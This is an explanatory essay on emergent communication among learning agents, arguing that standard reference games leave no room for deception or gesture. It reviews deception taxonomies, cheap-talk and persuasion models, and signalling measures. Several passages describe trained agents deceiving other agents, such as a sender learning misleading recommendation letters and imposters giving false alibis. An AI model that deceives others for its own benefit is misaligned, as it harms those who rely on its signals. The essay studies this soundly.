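# Deception and Nonverbal Signalling among Learning Agents, and Why Reference Games Cannot Show Them

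## Learning agents, messages and the reference game

Emergent language is a code that artificial agents develop through training, without anyone giving its symbols a meaning beforehand. Researchers first studied it to learn how human language might have begun. More recent work aims to build machines that coordinate with each other and, eventually, with people. Much of this research uses the reference game, in which a sender describes an object and a receiver picks it out. The standard game allows neither deception nor signalling by movement, posture or silence, though animals and people do both.

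An agent in this research is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in an observation and returns an action. Its policy gives the probability of each available action for each observation. After the agent acts, the environment returns a reward, a number that scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together, and each agent's reward can depend on what the others do. This is harder than training one agent because the other agents' behaviour keeps changing. Interest alignment is the degree to which the agents' rewards agree, and the rewards may be identical, partly shared or directly opposed.

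Researchers who want such agents to communicate usually add a message channel, a set of symbols or numbers that change only what another agent observes. These messages are normally cheap talk, which means that sending them does not directly reduce the sender's reward or commit the sender to anything, and the receiver cannot check them.

### One round of the game

The philosopher David Lewis described the original signalling game in his 1969 book *Convention*. As Denamganaï and Walker (2020) describe it in *ReferentialGym*, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver chooses an action based on that signal. Both do best when the action suits the state. In a reference game (or referential game), the state is a target object and the action is a choice among candidates.

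Suppose the candidates are a red triangle, a blue triangle and a red circle, and the target is the red triangle. The sender observes all three objects and which one is the target. It has ten symbols, numbered 0 to 9, none of which means anything yet, and it sends 7. The receiver observes the 7 and the same three objects in shuffled order, with the target unmarked. Its network assigns a probability of 0.4 to the red triangle, 0.35 to the red circle and 0.25 to the blue triangle, and it picks the red triangle. The guess is right, so both agents earn 1. If the receiver had picked the circle, both would have earned 0.

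*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the game that trains both agents after every round. The sender's training minimises −R log π(7), where R is the reward and π(7) is the probability that the sender's policy gave to symbol 7 for this target in this scene. This raises the probability when R is 1 and leaves the sender unchanged when R is 0, because the expression is then zero. The receiver's training minimises −log p(target), which is about 0.92 when the receiver gives the target a probability of 0.4 and falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The receiver finds out the target even after a wrong guess, so it learns from failures too. The agents swap roles between rounds, and a smaller additional term trains the receiver to produce the symbol it has just heard.

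The symbol 7 has no meaning in the first round, so an untrained receiver picks the right object about one time in three, by chance. Each success makes the sender slightly more likely to use the same symbol for that object again, and the receiver slightly more likely to interpret it the same way, until they settle on a convention. Whether 7 comes to mean "red", "triangle" or "red triangle" depends partly on which wrong candidates (distractors) the sender has had to rule out.

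The early deep-learning experiments differed mainly in scale. In 2016 Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni showed both agents two images and allowed one symbol per round. A year later Havrylov and Titov used 127 distractors and messages of up to 14 symbols, and their sender saw only the target. They also trained the pair differently, using a mathematical approximation that lets the receiver's error pass back through the message and adjust the sender directly. Many implementations go further and treat sender and receiver as a single network with a narrow channel of discrete symbols in the middle, so there are hardly two separate agents that could have different interests.

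### How much of the field uses it

Boldt and Mortensen (2024) gathered 73 sets of messages from published systems into *ELCC*, the Emergent Language Corpus Collection, so that others could compare them. In a brief, non-exhaustive literature review, they found 43 papers that use minor variations of the signalling game, which they judge to account for a plurality of systems in the field, if not a majority. Four of the collection's seven source systems are signalling games, two are navigation tasks, and one is the party game Werewolf, where some players gain by hiding which side they are on.

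Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a larger review, *Emergent Language*, which covers 181 publications and lists 86 under referential games. It also lists 32 under reconstruction games, in which the receiver must rebuild the target instead of choosing it from a set. These figures overlap, since one publication can appear under several types, and they include some surveys. Most of the studies are fully cooperative, a few mix shared and individual rewards, and Peters and colleagues found only one in which agents compete without any common goal. They suspect that full competition favours deceptive messages so heavily that no language would form.

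Both counts cover only message channels, so they are limited as evidence about communication in general. Peters and colleagues exclude work on implicit communication, such as the information carried by agents' positions. The corpora that Boldt and Mortensen collected record each symbol sent as an integer, so even the data from a navigation task leave out the agents' movements.

The reference game is popular for good practical reasons. It is simple to build, and an experimenter can change one variable at a time without disturbing much else. Training also tends to work. Boldt and Mortensen point out that agents in richer environments often fail to settle on stable behaviour, and that an apparent finding may depend on something as minor as the learning rate.

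Work published in 2026 still uses the game. Toquebiau and colleagues train small networks from scratch, as does *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026), where one agent hears a dog bark and the other must find the picture of a dog. *CtD* (2026) uses a variant with several targets at once. In other papers, large language models now play the two roles. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) has a pair of them play 200 rounds with four candidates per round, so guessing alone would succeed a quarter of the time. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) keeps the models fixed and improves their instructions, scoring the receiver 1 or 0 as before. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses models that also process images, and examines whether outsiders can still follow the resulting language.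 *GlossoGen* (2026) studies more complex interactions among language-model agents, but it too traces the field back to Lewis. These examples show that the game remains in regular use, but not what share of current research uses it.

Boldt and Mortensen limit emergent language to systems that start from scratch, with no training on human text. A language model has already learned a human language from text that includes a great deal of writing about lying. If it deceives another agent, the experimenter cannot conclude that the game produced the deception.

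### What counts as deception

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, cite Bond and Robinson's 1988 definition of deception as false communication that benefits the communicator. This definition is functional. It depends on what a signal does and who gains, not on the communicator's state of mind, so it covers both an insect's mimicry and a forged letter. Definitions written for human conversation usually require intent as well. Under those definitions, a person who gives the wrong train time in good faith has made a mistake. To deceive, they would have to know the right time and want the listener to miss the train.

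For neural networks, the functional approach is easier to use, because researchers have no agreed way to establish what a small network intends, or whether it intends anything. But it has to exclude accidents, since an untrained sender emits symbols at random, and one will occasionally mislead a rival and increase the sender's reward. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, raise the same problem with animals. One individual may deceive another by chance, when its behaviour has neither the intention nor the biological function of deceiving. Training offers a counterpart to biological function. If a misleading signal persists because it raised the sender's reward, that benefit explains the behaviour.

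Bond and Robinson's wording also fits false statements better than silence, which contains nothing false. Moreover, a simple receiver may have no identifiable beliefs, only responses. To cover both cases, deception can be defined as a signal or act that moves another agent towards a false belief, or towards the behaviour that such a belief would produce, and that benefits the deceiver. Concealment is withholding or masking information that another agent would use, and it can produce the same result without any false signal.

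Lying is the most familiar form of deception. In Among Us, a video game in which a few secret "imposters" kill the other players while pretending to be ordinary crew, an imposter lies when it tells the group it was in a different room at the time of a killing. A lie of this kind needs a language with settled meanings. In the first round of a reference game, the symbol 7 cannot be false because it does not mean anything yet.

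Concealment and misleading by action need no words, and Whiten and Byrne's records of baboons include examples of both. A yellow baboon that finds a choice piece of food sometimes turns its back so that others can't see the food. In another case, an aggressive baboon was chasing a second one, which suddenly stopped and took up the alert posture baboons adopt when they spot a predator or a neighbouring group, although neither was there. The pursuer looked for the source of the alarm and never resumed the chase.

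Movement can also conceal behaviour. One female hamadryas baboon spent 20 minutes shifting about two metres, still seated, until she was behind a rock about 50 cm high, where she groomed a younger male. The group's leader could see her back and the top of her head, but not her hands. On a functional reading, this is enough to count as concealment, but Whiten and Byrne also wanted to know whether she was representing what the leader could see. They thought the record favoured this, since a simple rule such as "move until he is out of sight" would not have produced a posture fitted so closely to his line of view. The evidence is limited. They wrote to 115 primatologists, and their 75 records include every case submitted, even those they considered doubtful.

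### Three ways of classifying it

Whiten and Byrne used these records to build a taxonomy of five functional classes, which describe what the behaviour achieves, and divided them into thirteen subclasses. An animal may conceal something, distract the target, or create a false image of itself. It may also use a third party as a tool to manipulate the target, or deflect the target's attention onto a third party, the "fall guy".

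Barton Whaley's typology comes from military deception. Pappa and Dirie (2025) summarise its central division as one between dissimulating, or hiding what is real, and simulating, or showing what is false. Dissimulating includes masking a real object so that it becomes invisible, as with a camouflaged tank, and simulating includes inventing something that doesn't exist, as with a dummy tank.

The third taxonomy, for conversation, comes from interpersonal deception theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon introduced in 1996. EBSCO's *Interpersonal deception theory* divides deception into falsification (saying something untrue), concealment (hiding the truth) and equivocation (avoiding a clear statement). *Interpersonal deception*, by Buller, Burgoon and colleagues, reports an experiment comparing how people behave when they use each type. Equivocation is the useful addition here because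 a vague answer can mislead without containing a false sentence.

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies all three schemes to agents playing Among Us in a three-dimensional world. A false alibi has a label in each scheme: creating an image in Whiten and Byrne's, inventing in Whaley's, and falsification in Buller and Burgoon's. Only the first two have labels for the eleven kinds of nonverbal deception that the paper distinguishes, such as an imposter standing at a workstation and pretending to do a task. The paper describes physical action as central to all three traditions, but its labelling suggests that Buller and Burgoon's conversational scheme is a poor guide to it. Their theory instead treats bodily behaviour as something that accompanies deceptive speech and may leak the truth.

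### Gestures and implicit signals

A nonverbal signal carries information through movement, position, gesture, timing or inaction instead of through a message channel. Some nonverbal signals are as deliberate as speech. A person who points at a cup, for example, moves their arm only to direct someone's attention to it, as they could by saying "cup".

Other signals are by-products of behaviour that has its own purpose. A wolf closing in on prey from the left is trying to catch it, but its position also shows the rest of the pack where a gap remains. Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues, who work on human-robot interaction, call this implicit communication because the behaviour itself conveys information that nobody is deliberately sending. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) places animal communication on a spectrum from explicit to implicit. Chimpanzees,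 macaques and gentoo penguins have varied repertoires of calls. Reef fish signal silently by shaking their bodies, and octopuses by punching their hunting partners. Towards the implicit end, lions read the posture of other pride members while stalking, and wolves and dolphins adjust their formation to where the others are and which way they face.

Breazeal's definition depends on what is deliberate, so it brings back the difficulty about intent. Grupen and colleagues avoid this by looking at what each agent observes and does. When two pursuers chase an evader using only implicit signals, the first pursuer observes three positions (its own, its partner's and the evader's) and chooses a movement. With an explicit channel, it also observes a message from its partner and chooses a message to send. An implicit signal is then whatever one agent can pick up passively from another's physical position,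 so identifying one doesn't require deciding what either agent meant.

This doesn't settle how to classify a gesture when an agent has a body but no message channel. A reasonable test is whether the movement would still be worth making if no other agent could observe it. The wolf's approach would be, but pointing and the octopus's punch would not.

The baboon's false alarm also fails the test, though it uses a movement that normally passes. Baboons have their own reasons to scan the horizon, and others learn something by watching them do it. Whiten and Byrne's definition of tactical deception requires that the act come from the animal's normal repertoire and that its deceptive use be rare compared with its honest use. If most alert postures were false, the pursuer would have had no reason to stop and look.

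## Why a reference game leaves no room for lying or gesture

The baboon that faked an alarm escaped by misleading its pursuer. The sender in a reference game gains nothing by misleading the receiver, because it earns a reward only when the receiver picks the right object. It also has no body, so it cannot signal by posture or movement. Lifting one of these restrictions would leave the other in place.

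### Misleading the receiver never pays

Suppose two agents have settled on a code in which 7 means the red triangle, 3 the red circle and 5 the blue triangle. The target is the red triangle. If the sender sends 7, the receiver picks correctly and both earn 1. If the sender sends 3, the receiver picks the circle and both earn 0.

The same reasoning applies to any code and any receiver. Let p(t | m) be the probability that the receiver picks the target t after message m. The sender gets 1 if the receiver picks the target and 0 otherwise, and the message affects this payoff only through the pick, so the sender's expected payoff is p(t | m). The sender gains by replacing one message with another only if the new message makes the right pick more likely. Deception requires a message that makes the right pick less likely and still benefits the sender, and no message can do both. Concealment can't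 benefit the sender either, because withholding useful information also lowers p(t | m).

If some message would lead the receiver to the target, a message that causes a wrong pick is strictly worse for the sender, so it is never a best response. If the receiver ignores messages, a false one neither helps nor hurts the sender. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain more generally in *Cheap Talk* that a misinformed listener makes choices that are bad for the listener and, if the two parties' interests are close enough, bad for the speaker too.

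Senders do mislead receivers by accident, especially early in training, but the usual algorithms never reinforce a message for misleading them. Toquebiau and colleagues use a scheme in which a failed round leaves the sender unchanged. Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game*, subtract the predicted reward from the actual reward, so a message becomes less likely if it fails when the sender's network predicted success.

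The proof considers each round separately, as these training methods do. A sender that took later rounds into account might accept failure in one round to teach the receiver a better code, but the receiver would share the later gains.

### What the other rules exclude

Agents in the standard reference game cannot gesture because they have nothing to move. If they did have something to move, they could point or learn from each other's movements even with identical interests. Fixed features of the game other than the shared payoff exclude further kinds of signalling.

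| Fixed feature | What it rules out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same payoff for both agents | Deception and concealment at the receiver's expense | A worse pick lowers the sender's reward as well |
| No action except the message | Gestures, implicit signals and misleading by movement | The sender has no body and no other task for the receiver to observe |
| One step | Delay or silence as a signal, and trust that one agent builds up and then abuses | The sender sends one message, the receiver picks, and the round ends |
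| Two agents | Eavesdropping, and using or blaming a third party | There is nobody else to hide from or to blame |
| No prior meaning | False statements at the start of training | A symbol cannot be false until the agents use it consistently |
| No cost | Signals that are credible because they are expensive, and silence that saves effort | Every message is equally cheap |

In a game that Evtimova and colleagues described in 2017, the sender sees a picture of a mammal and the receiver has a list of written descriptions. The two exchange messages for up to ten steps, and the receiver decides when to stop and choose. This relaxes the one-step rule, and conversations were longer for animals that were harder for a separate image classifier to recognise (a correlation of −0.81). But Evtimova and colleagues list as a limitation that their game, like any existing referential game, "does not require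 any action, other than speaking". They expected future work to combine such games with research on agents that act in an environment.

Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that successful communication is the whole purpose of a referential game, whereas in other settings it helps the players get something else, such as a valuable object. This difference matters most for implicit signals. A sender that only describes objects does not hunt or forage, so it has no ordinary behaviour that could give information away.

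Researchers can put movement into the game without changing the payoff. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) replaced symbols, which take no energy to send, with a robot that moves to a location on a grid. A camera observes where the robot stops and must infer which of several intents it was given. Each step uses energy, and some intents are more common than others, so the efficient code uses short movements for common intents. This also helps agents that have never trained together, because they can work out the same code from the energy each movement takes. Bullard and colleagues call this implicit communication, but the robot moves only to inform the camera, so its movement is more like pointing than like a wolf's approach.

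In *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024), Boldt and Mortensen write that many environments in the field use a single step, simple observations and two agents, and that these "preclude observing almost all pragmatic and sociolinguistic phenomena". Pragmatics concerns meaning that depends on context, and sociolinguistics concerns language within groups. They recommend more agents, interaction over time, and embodiment. Those changes would make gesture possible, but they do not include conflicting interests. Even in a large group, robots that all share one reward would have no reason to deceive a teammate at its expense.

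The lack of prior meaning is a weaker restriction, because it disappears as the agents learn. Once they use 7 consistently for the red triangle, sending 7 for the circle would be false. However, a code isn't false just because it is unusual. Farrell and Rabin note that a speaker could say "my ability is low" when it is high and "my ability is high" when it is low, and a listener who understood this would be fully informed.

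The meaning of a learned symbol can be hard to determine. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which Bouchacourt and Baroni trained two agents on photographs of about 500 kinds of object, then tested them on images of random noise. The agents communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs. Their symbols therefore did not stand for categories such as "dog", and the agents were probably using them to compare shallow visual properties. An observer who thought one of those symbols meant "dog" could mistake an accurate message for a lie.

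If anything, lying is easier when symbols are free to send, but free symbols lack one source of credibility. In the economist Michael Spence's account of signalling, which Farrell and Rabin contrast with ordinary talk, an able worker can prove her ability by getting more education than a less able worker would be willing to get. A free symbol can't provide this kind of proof, because it is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true.

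### When talk is credible

Agents can be honest with each other even when their payoffs differ. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally knows her own ability, and a company called Rayco must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and 1 to Rayco. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to her and 3 to Rayco. The wrong job is worth 0 to both. Sally and Rayco always agree on which job is better, so she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. Likewise, the sender in a reference game would still have no reason to lie if it and the receiver got different rewards for a correct pick.

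Now suppose the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally even when her ability is low. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and a sensible employer will ignore the claim. Without any information, giving her the undemanding job is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average and giving her the demanding one is worth 0.5, so Rayco always gives her the undemanding job. Farrell and Rabin call a type of speaker "self-signalling" if speakers of that type, and only they, want the listener to believe they are that type. Neither type of Sally is self-signalling in this version, so Rayco learns nothing about her ability from what she says.

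Conflict can end communication without producing any successful deception. Even without conflict, there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone) in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores her. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meanings of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the claim. Untrained agents have no usual meanings to start from, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

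An agent can also benefit from concealing information when interests differ. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her for that task, and she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5. If she keeps quiet and Rayco thinks each task is equally likely to be the one worth doing, it does best to hire her as a manager who will choose the task herself, and each gets 3. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a class of economic models that isolate this behaviour by making information verifiable, so agents can withhold it but cannot lie.

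### A small conflict makes messages vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests partly align. In the usual worked example, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender observes θ and sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses a number y. The receiver's payoff is −(θ − y)² and the sender's is −(θ + b − y)² (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk*, 2024). The receiver wants y to equal θ, and the sender wants it to be higher by b. Both know b. When b is 0, the game is close to a reference game, except that the receiver estimates a number instead of picking an object.

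Precise reports cannot be an equilibrium if b is positive. If the receiver believed them, the sender would add b to every report. If the receiver then subtracted b, the sender would add 2b, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several intervals contains θ.

The boundaries between the intervals follow from the payoffs. Call them a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on, ending at 1. A receiver who knows only that θ lies between two boundaries does best by choosing the midpoint. A sender whose state is exactly at the boundary aᵢ must be indifferent between the interval below and the one above, since otherwise senders close to that boundary would switch. Its preferred choice, aᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

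aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging this gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. The lowest has length a₁, the next a₁ + 4b, the next a₁ + 8b. Adding up the first i lengths gives

aᵢ = i·a₁ + 2i(i − 1)b

If there are N intervals, the last boundary must be 1, so N·a₁ = 1 − 2N(N − 1)b. Since a₁ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

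When b = 0.05, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three intervals, which is allowed, and 1.2 for four, which is not. The most informative equilibrium therefore has three intervals, with boundaries at (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133 and 2 × 0.133 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.467.

| True state | Receiver's choice |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A sender whose state is 0.4 wants the receiver to choose 0.45. If it reports honestly, the receiver chooses 0.3. If it exaggerates, the receiver chooses 0.733, which is much further from 0.45, so the sender reports honestly. Farrell and Rabin explain that vague messages can be credible because the only exaggerations available are too large to be tempting.

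The receiver ends up with a true but imprecise belief that θ is between 0.133 and 0.467, and it has no reason to revise this. While the agents are still learning, an exaggerating sender may fool a receiver that takes its reports literally, but the advantage lasts only until the receiver adjusts. The conflict leaves both agents worse off. The receiver's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing and zero if it knew θ exactly. The sender's average loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the receiver always knew θ.

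As the bias b grows, the number of intervals falls, and once b reaches 0.25 a single message can convey nothing. When interests are completely opposed, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling, as MIT OpenCourseWare notes. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that prolonged cheap talk extends the range of possible payoffs for intermediate biases, between 1/8 and about 0.35. Some of these biases are above 0.25, where one message is useless. The one-step rule can therefore limit honest communication between agents whose interests differ, as well as signals such as delay.

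### How deception can last

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows exactly how the sender's interests differ from its own. Deception can persist when the receiver doesn't know what kind of sender it faces.

Suppose that food lies either on the left or on the right, with equal probability, and a receiver must choose a side. Eighty per cent of senders want it to find the food and report the correct side. The other 20% want it to fail and always report the opposite side. The receiver cannot tell them apart. When it hears "left", the probability that the food is on the left is

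(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The receiver succeeds 80% of the time if it follows the message, 50% if it ignores it, and 20% if it does the opposite. It therefore follows every message, and every liar succeeds in misleading it. No agent has a reason to change, because honest senders benefit when the receiver finds the food, liars benefit when it fails, and the receiver would do worse by distrusting everyone.

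The receiver's 80% confidence is correct across all the senders it meets. But each time it meets a liar, its confidence in a false claim rises from 50% to 80%, and it goes to the wrong side, as the liar wanted. This meets the functional definition of deception. The deception works as long as most senders are honest. If most were liars, the receiver would do better to go to the side opposite the one the message indicates, and the liars' messages would lead it to the food.

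The example would also work with a single sender instead of a population, provided the sender's interests changed from round to round and the receiver could not observe the change. Werewolf and other hidden-role games rely on similar uncertainty about who is on whose side. A standard reference game removes this uncertainty by giving the sender and receiver the same payoff in every round.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews several related changes to Crawford and Sobel's model, including some honest senders and naive receivers, credulous receivers, lying that lowers the sender's utility, and uncertainty about the sender's bias. Blume, Board and Kawamura's own model has none of these features, and they argue that deception is not a meaningful concept in it because its messages have no intrinsic meaning. That is reasonable for their equilibrium, where a message means only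 what the sender's strategy makes it mean. In the food example, however, the honest majority gives messages a conventional meaning that the liars exploit. A learned code could also acquire meanings that liars exploit, even though its symbols meant nothing at first.

### When the sender can commit

In all these games, the sender chooses its message after observing the state. In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, the sender instead chooses a rule for its signals before observing the state, tells the receiver the rule, and must follow it.

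*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard example of a professor who writes recommendation letters. One third of the students are strong and two thirds are weak. The professor earns 1 for every student a company hires. The company earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one, and gets 0 if it doesn't hire. The company cannot judge the students itself.

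| Professor's rule | Professor's average payoff | Company's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Give no useful information | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend only strong students | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend all strong students and half of the weak ones | 2/3 | 0 |

Under the last rule, a recommended student is equally likely to be strong or weak, so the company is barely willing to hire. If the professor recommended slightly fewer weak students, the company would prefer to hire. The rule works only because the professor is bound by it. A professor who could choose freely after meeting each student would recommend them all, and the company would then ignore the letters.

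The company knows the rule, so its beliefs are accurate on average, like the receiver's in the food example. Yet when the professor recommends a weak student, the company's estimate of the probability that the student is strong rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the professor benefits from the mistake. That letter is deceptive under the functional definition, even though the professor has announced how often weak students will be recommended.

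Commitment sometimes favours truthful signals. In Crawford and Sobel's example, a sender with a bias of 0.05 would do best to commit to reporting θ exactly, which would reduce its average loss from about 0.018 to 0.0025. The professor gains from mixing true and misleading letters because a hire gives the professor the same payoff whether the student is strong or weak.

Lin and colleagues extend persuasion to learning agents in what they call Markov signalling games. At each of many steps, the sender observes the full state and sends a message. The receiver, which sees less, then chooses an action that affects both agents' rewards and the next state. The agents have separate reward functions. Lin and colleagues rely on repeated interaction rather than assuming commitment, and they add "obedience constraints" to the sender's training. These penalise a signal if the receiver would have done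 better to respond as though it had received a different one.

In the letter task, senders trained with the constraints learned the rule that is best for the professor. The constraints helped keep the receiver listening, and senders trained by the corresponding methods without the constraints ended up conveying nothing useful. An older method, which passes the receiver's learning signal back to the sender, produced honest letters. The conflict of interest was the same in each case, so it does not by itself explain the misleading letters.

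These games remove the shared payoff and the one-step rule, but the sender still acts only by sending messages. In another of Lin and colleagues' tasks, the sender wants the receiver to reach a red apple and the receiver wants a green one. Only the receiver can move, so the informed sender can't point to an apple, walk towards the wrong one, or give away a location by looking for it.

### Helpful lies and opposed listeners

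One objection to the common-payoff argument is that a false message can benefit both parties when the receiver is biased or limited. Suppose a guide and a hiker share a reward of 1 if the hiker crosses a bridge safely, −20 if it collapses, and 0 if the hiker takes another route. The chance of collapse is 10%, so crossing is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, but the hiker ignores any risk below 20%. If the guide tells the truth, the hiker crosses. If the guide says the risk is 50%, the hiker believes it and takes the other route, which raises their shared expected reward from −1.1 to 0.

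This is a valid objection to the broad claim that agents with a shared reward never deceive each other. A sender may have an incentive to deceive the receiver when doing so raises the receiver's reward, though not when it lowers it. The objection doesn't affect the proof for the reference game, where the only relevant belief is about which object is the target and the receiver is rewarded for getting it right. If a receiver consistently misread 7 as the circle and 3 as the triangle, the sender would learn to send 3 for the triangle. The receiver would then pick correctly, and the agents would have a different code.

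Lin and colleagues report that a "somewhat deceptive" sender need not reduce the agents' combined reward. This offers some support for harmless deception, but the receiver can still be worse off. In the letter task, honest letters and the professor's preferred letters both produce a combined payoff of 2/3, but the preferred letters reduce the share of the company, which is the receiver, from 1/3 to zero.

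Researchers could add a listener with opposed interests, but the sender can benefit from hiding information only if its partner has some advantage over that listener, such as a secret shared with the sender or a better view of the objects. Suppose the sender earns 1 if its partner picks the target and loses 1 if an eavesdropper does. The sender then has a reason to inform its partner while hiding information from the eavesdropper. But if both listeners receive the same messages, see the same candidates and respond in the same way, they are equally likely to be right, and the sender's average payoff is zero whatever it sends.

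A game with an eavesdropper could reveal deception or concealment, and it could reasonably be called a reference game. It would not be the standard one, because it has a third agent and the players no longer share a payoff. This definition of the standard game matches how researchers describe their own games. Lazaridou and Baroni say that the agents in the representative studies they review share their reward, and Bullard and colleagues describe referential games as fully cooperative with a common payoff. An eavesdropper would change the incentives, but if the sender could still only send symbols, it could mislead only through its messages.

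## How researchers measure whether a signal informs or misleads

Agents with bodies and conflicting rewards can gesture and deceive, but an experimenter still has to show that they did. The experimenter has to establish that one agent's signal affects another agent, then determine whether it brings that agent closer to the truth or further from it. Researchers designed most existing measures for message channels between cooperating agents, and they only detect whether a signal carries information or has an effect.

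### Sending information and using it

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message changes its behaviour compared with an empty one. Among the measures then in use, they found only one designed to detect listening.

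An agent's messages can predict its actions even when no other agent receives them. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small games in which their interests partly overlapped. In each round the agents saw a new, random table of payoffs, exchanged symbols without penalty, and then each chose an action. The symbols came to predict the sender's own next action, as if the agents were announcing their plans. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The original messages still predicted their senders' actions about as well, with a score of 0.198 compared with 0.202 in normal training.

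This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so the message reflected that action even when the message output was untrained. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent a separate network for messages, the score fell to 0.028. The listeners had little reason to pay attention to the messages anyway, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table.

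Positive signalling is even weaker evidence of communication when the signal is movement. An agent that walks to its goal reveals something about the goal whether or not anyone is watching, so the evidence has to come from the observer's response.

What counts as a response is also debatable. Peters and colleagues count a receiver as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. That would include a wary agent that considers a claim and rejects it, which a test based on changes in behaviour would miss.

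### What a higher reward shows

In a reference game, reward is good evidence of communication because the receiver has no other way to beat chance. It is weaker evidence when agents can also act in the world. Lowe and colleagues still accept a rise in reward after adding a channel as sufficient evidence that agents use it. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious about this comparison because adding a channel makes the network larger, and the extra capacity may help it learn even if the agents never communicate.

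Scrambled messages are a better control because they leave the network the same size. In the simplest of Lowe and colleagues' games, the average reward was 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones, so the messages were not helping. But the lack of a gain doesn't prove that agents never communicate. They may use messages to coordinate even when following a learned convention would earn them just as much.

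Even a real gain in reward does not show which signal caused it. Lazaridou and Baroni mention studies in which agents exchanged information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, regardless of what their messages contained. A researcher who compared only rewards could attribute the gain to the symbols instead of this nonverbal signal.

### Mutual information and causal influence

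Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a message m and an action a, it is

I(m; a) = Σ p(m, a) log₂ [p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a))]

The sum covers every pair of message and action, and p(m, a) is the probability that the two occur together. If messages and actions are independent, each ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

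What the result measures depends on whose action goes into the formula. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses two versions. Speaker consistency, the score in the scrambling experiment, compares an agent's message with its own action, so it measures signalling. Instantaneous coordination compares the message with another agent's next action, so it measures listening.

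Instantaneous coordination can miss listening that depends on context. Suppose the first agent chooses actions 1 and 2 equally often and always truthfully announces which it will choose. The second agent does best to copy the first in half the games and to choose the other action in the rest. It uses the message every time, but across all the games it chooses action 1 half the time whichever message it hears, so instantaneous coordination is zero. Lowe and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue for a causal measure.

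Causal influence avoids the problem by asking what the receiver would have done in the same situation if the signal had been different. Let s be the receiver's situation. The experimenter first averages the receiver's policy over the alternative signals m′, weighting each by its probability:

p̄(a | s) = Σ p(m′ | s) p(a | m′, s)

Then the experimenter compares this average with the policy after the actual signal:

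c = Σ p(a | m, s) log₂ [p(a | m, s) / p̄(a | s)]

Here the sum is over the receiver's actions. This quantity is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Its average over the signals the sender might send equals the mutual information between signal and action in that situation. In the copying example, this average is one bit in every game. Lowe and colleagues calculated their version for the agents in the payoff games and found that it was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

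The signal in these formulas can be an ordinary action instead of a message. Jaques and colleagues first applied causal influence to such actions, and rewarded some agents for influencing others. In one of their games, where agents collect apples and clean a river, an agent with this reward moved only when it was going after an apple. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see, the second agent's planned actions changed. When it stood still, an agent at the river could infer that no apples had appeared. Work on pursuit games applies the same idea to agents' positions.

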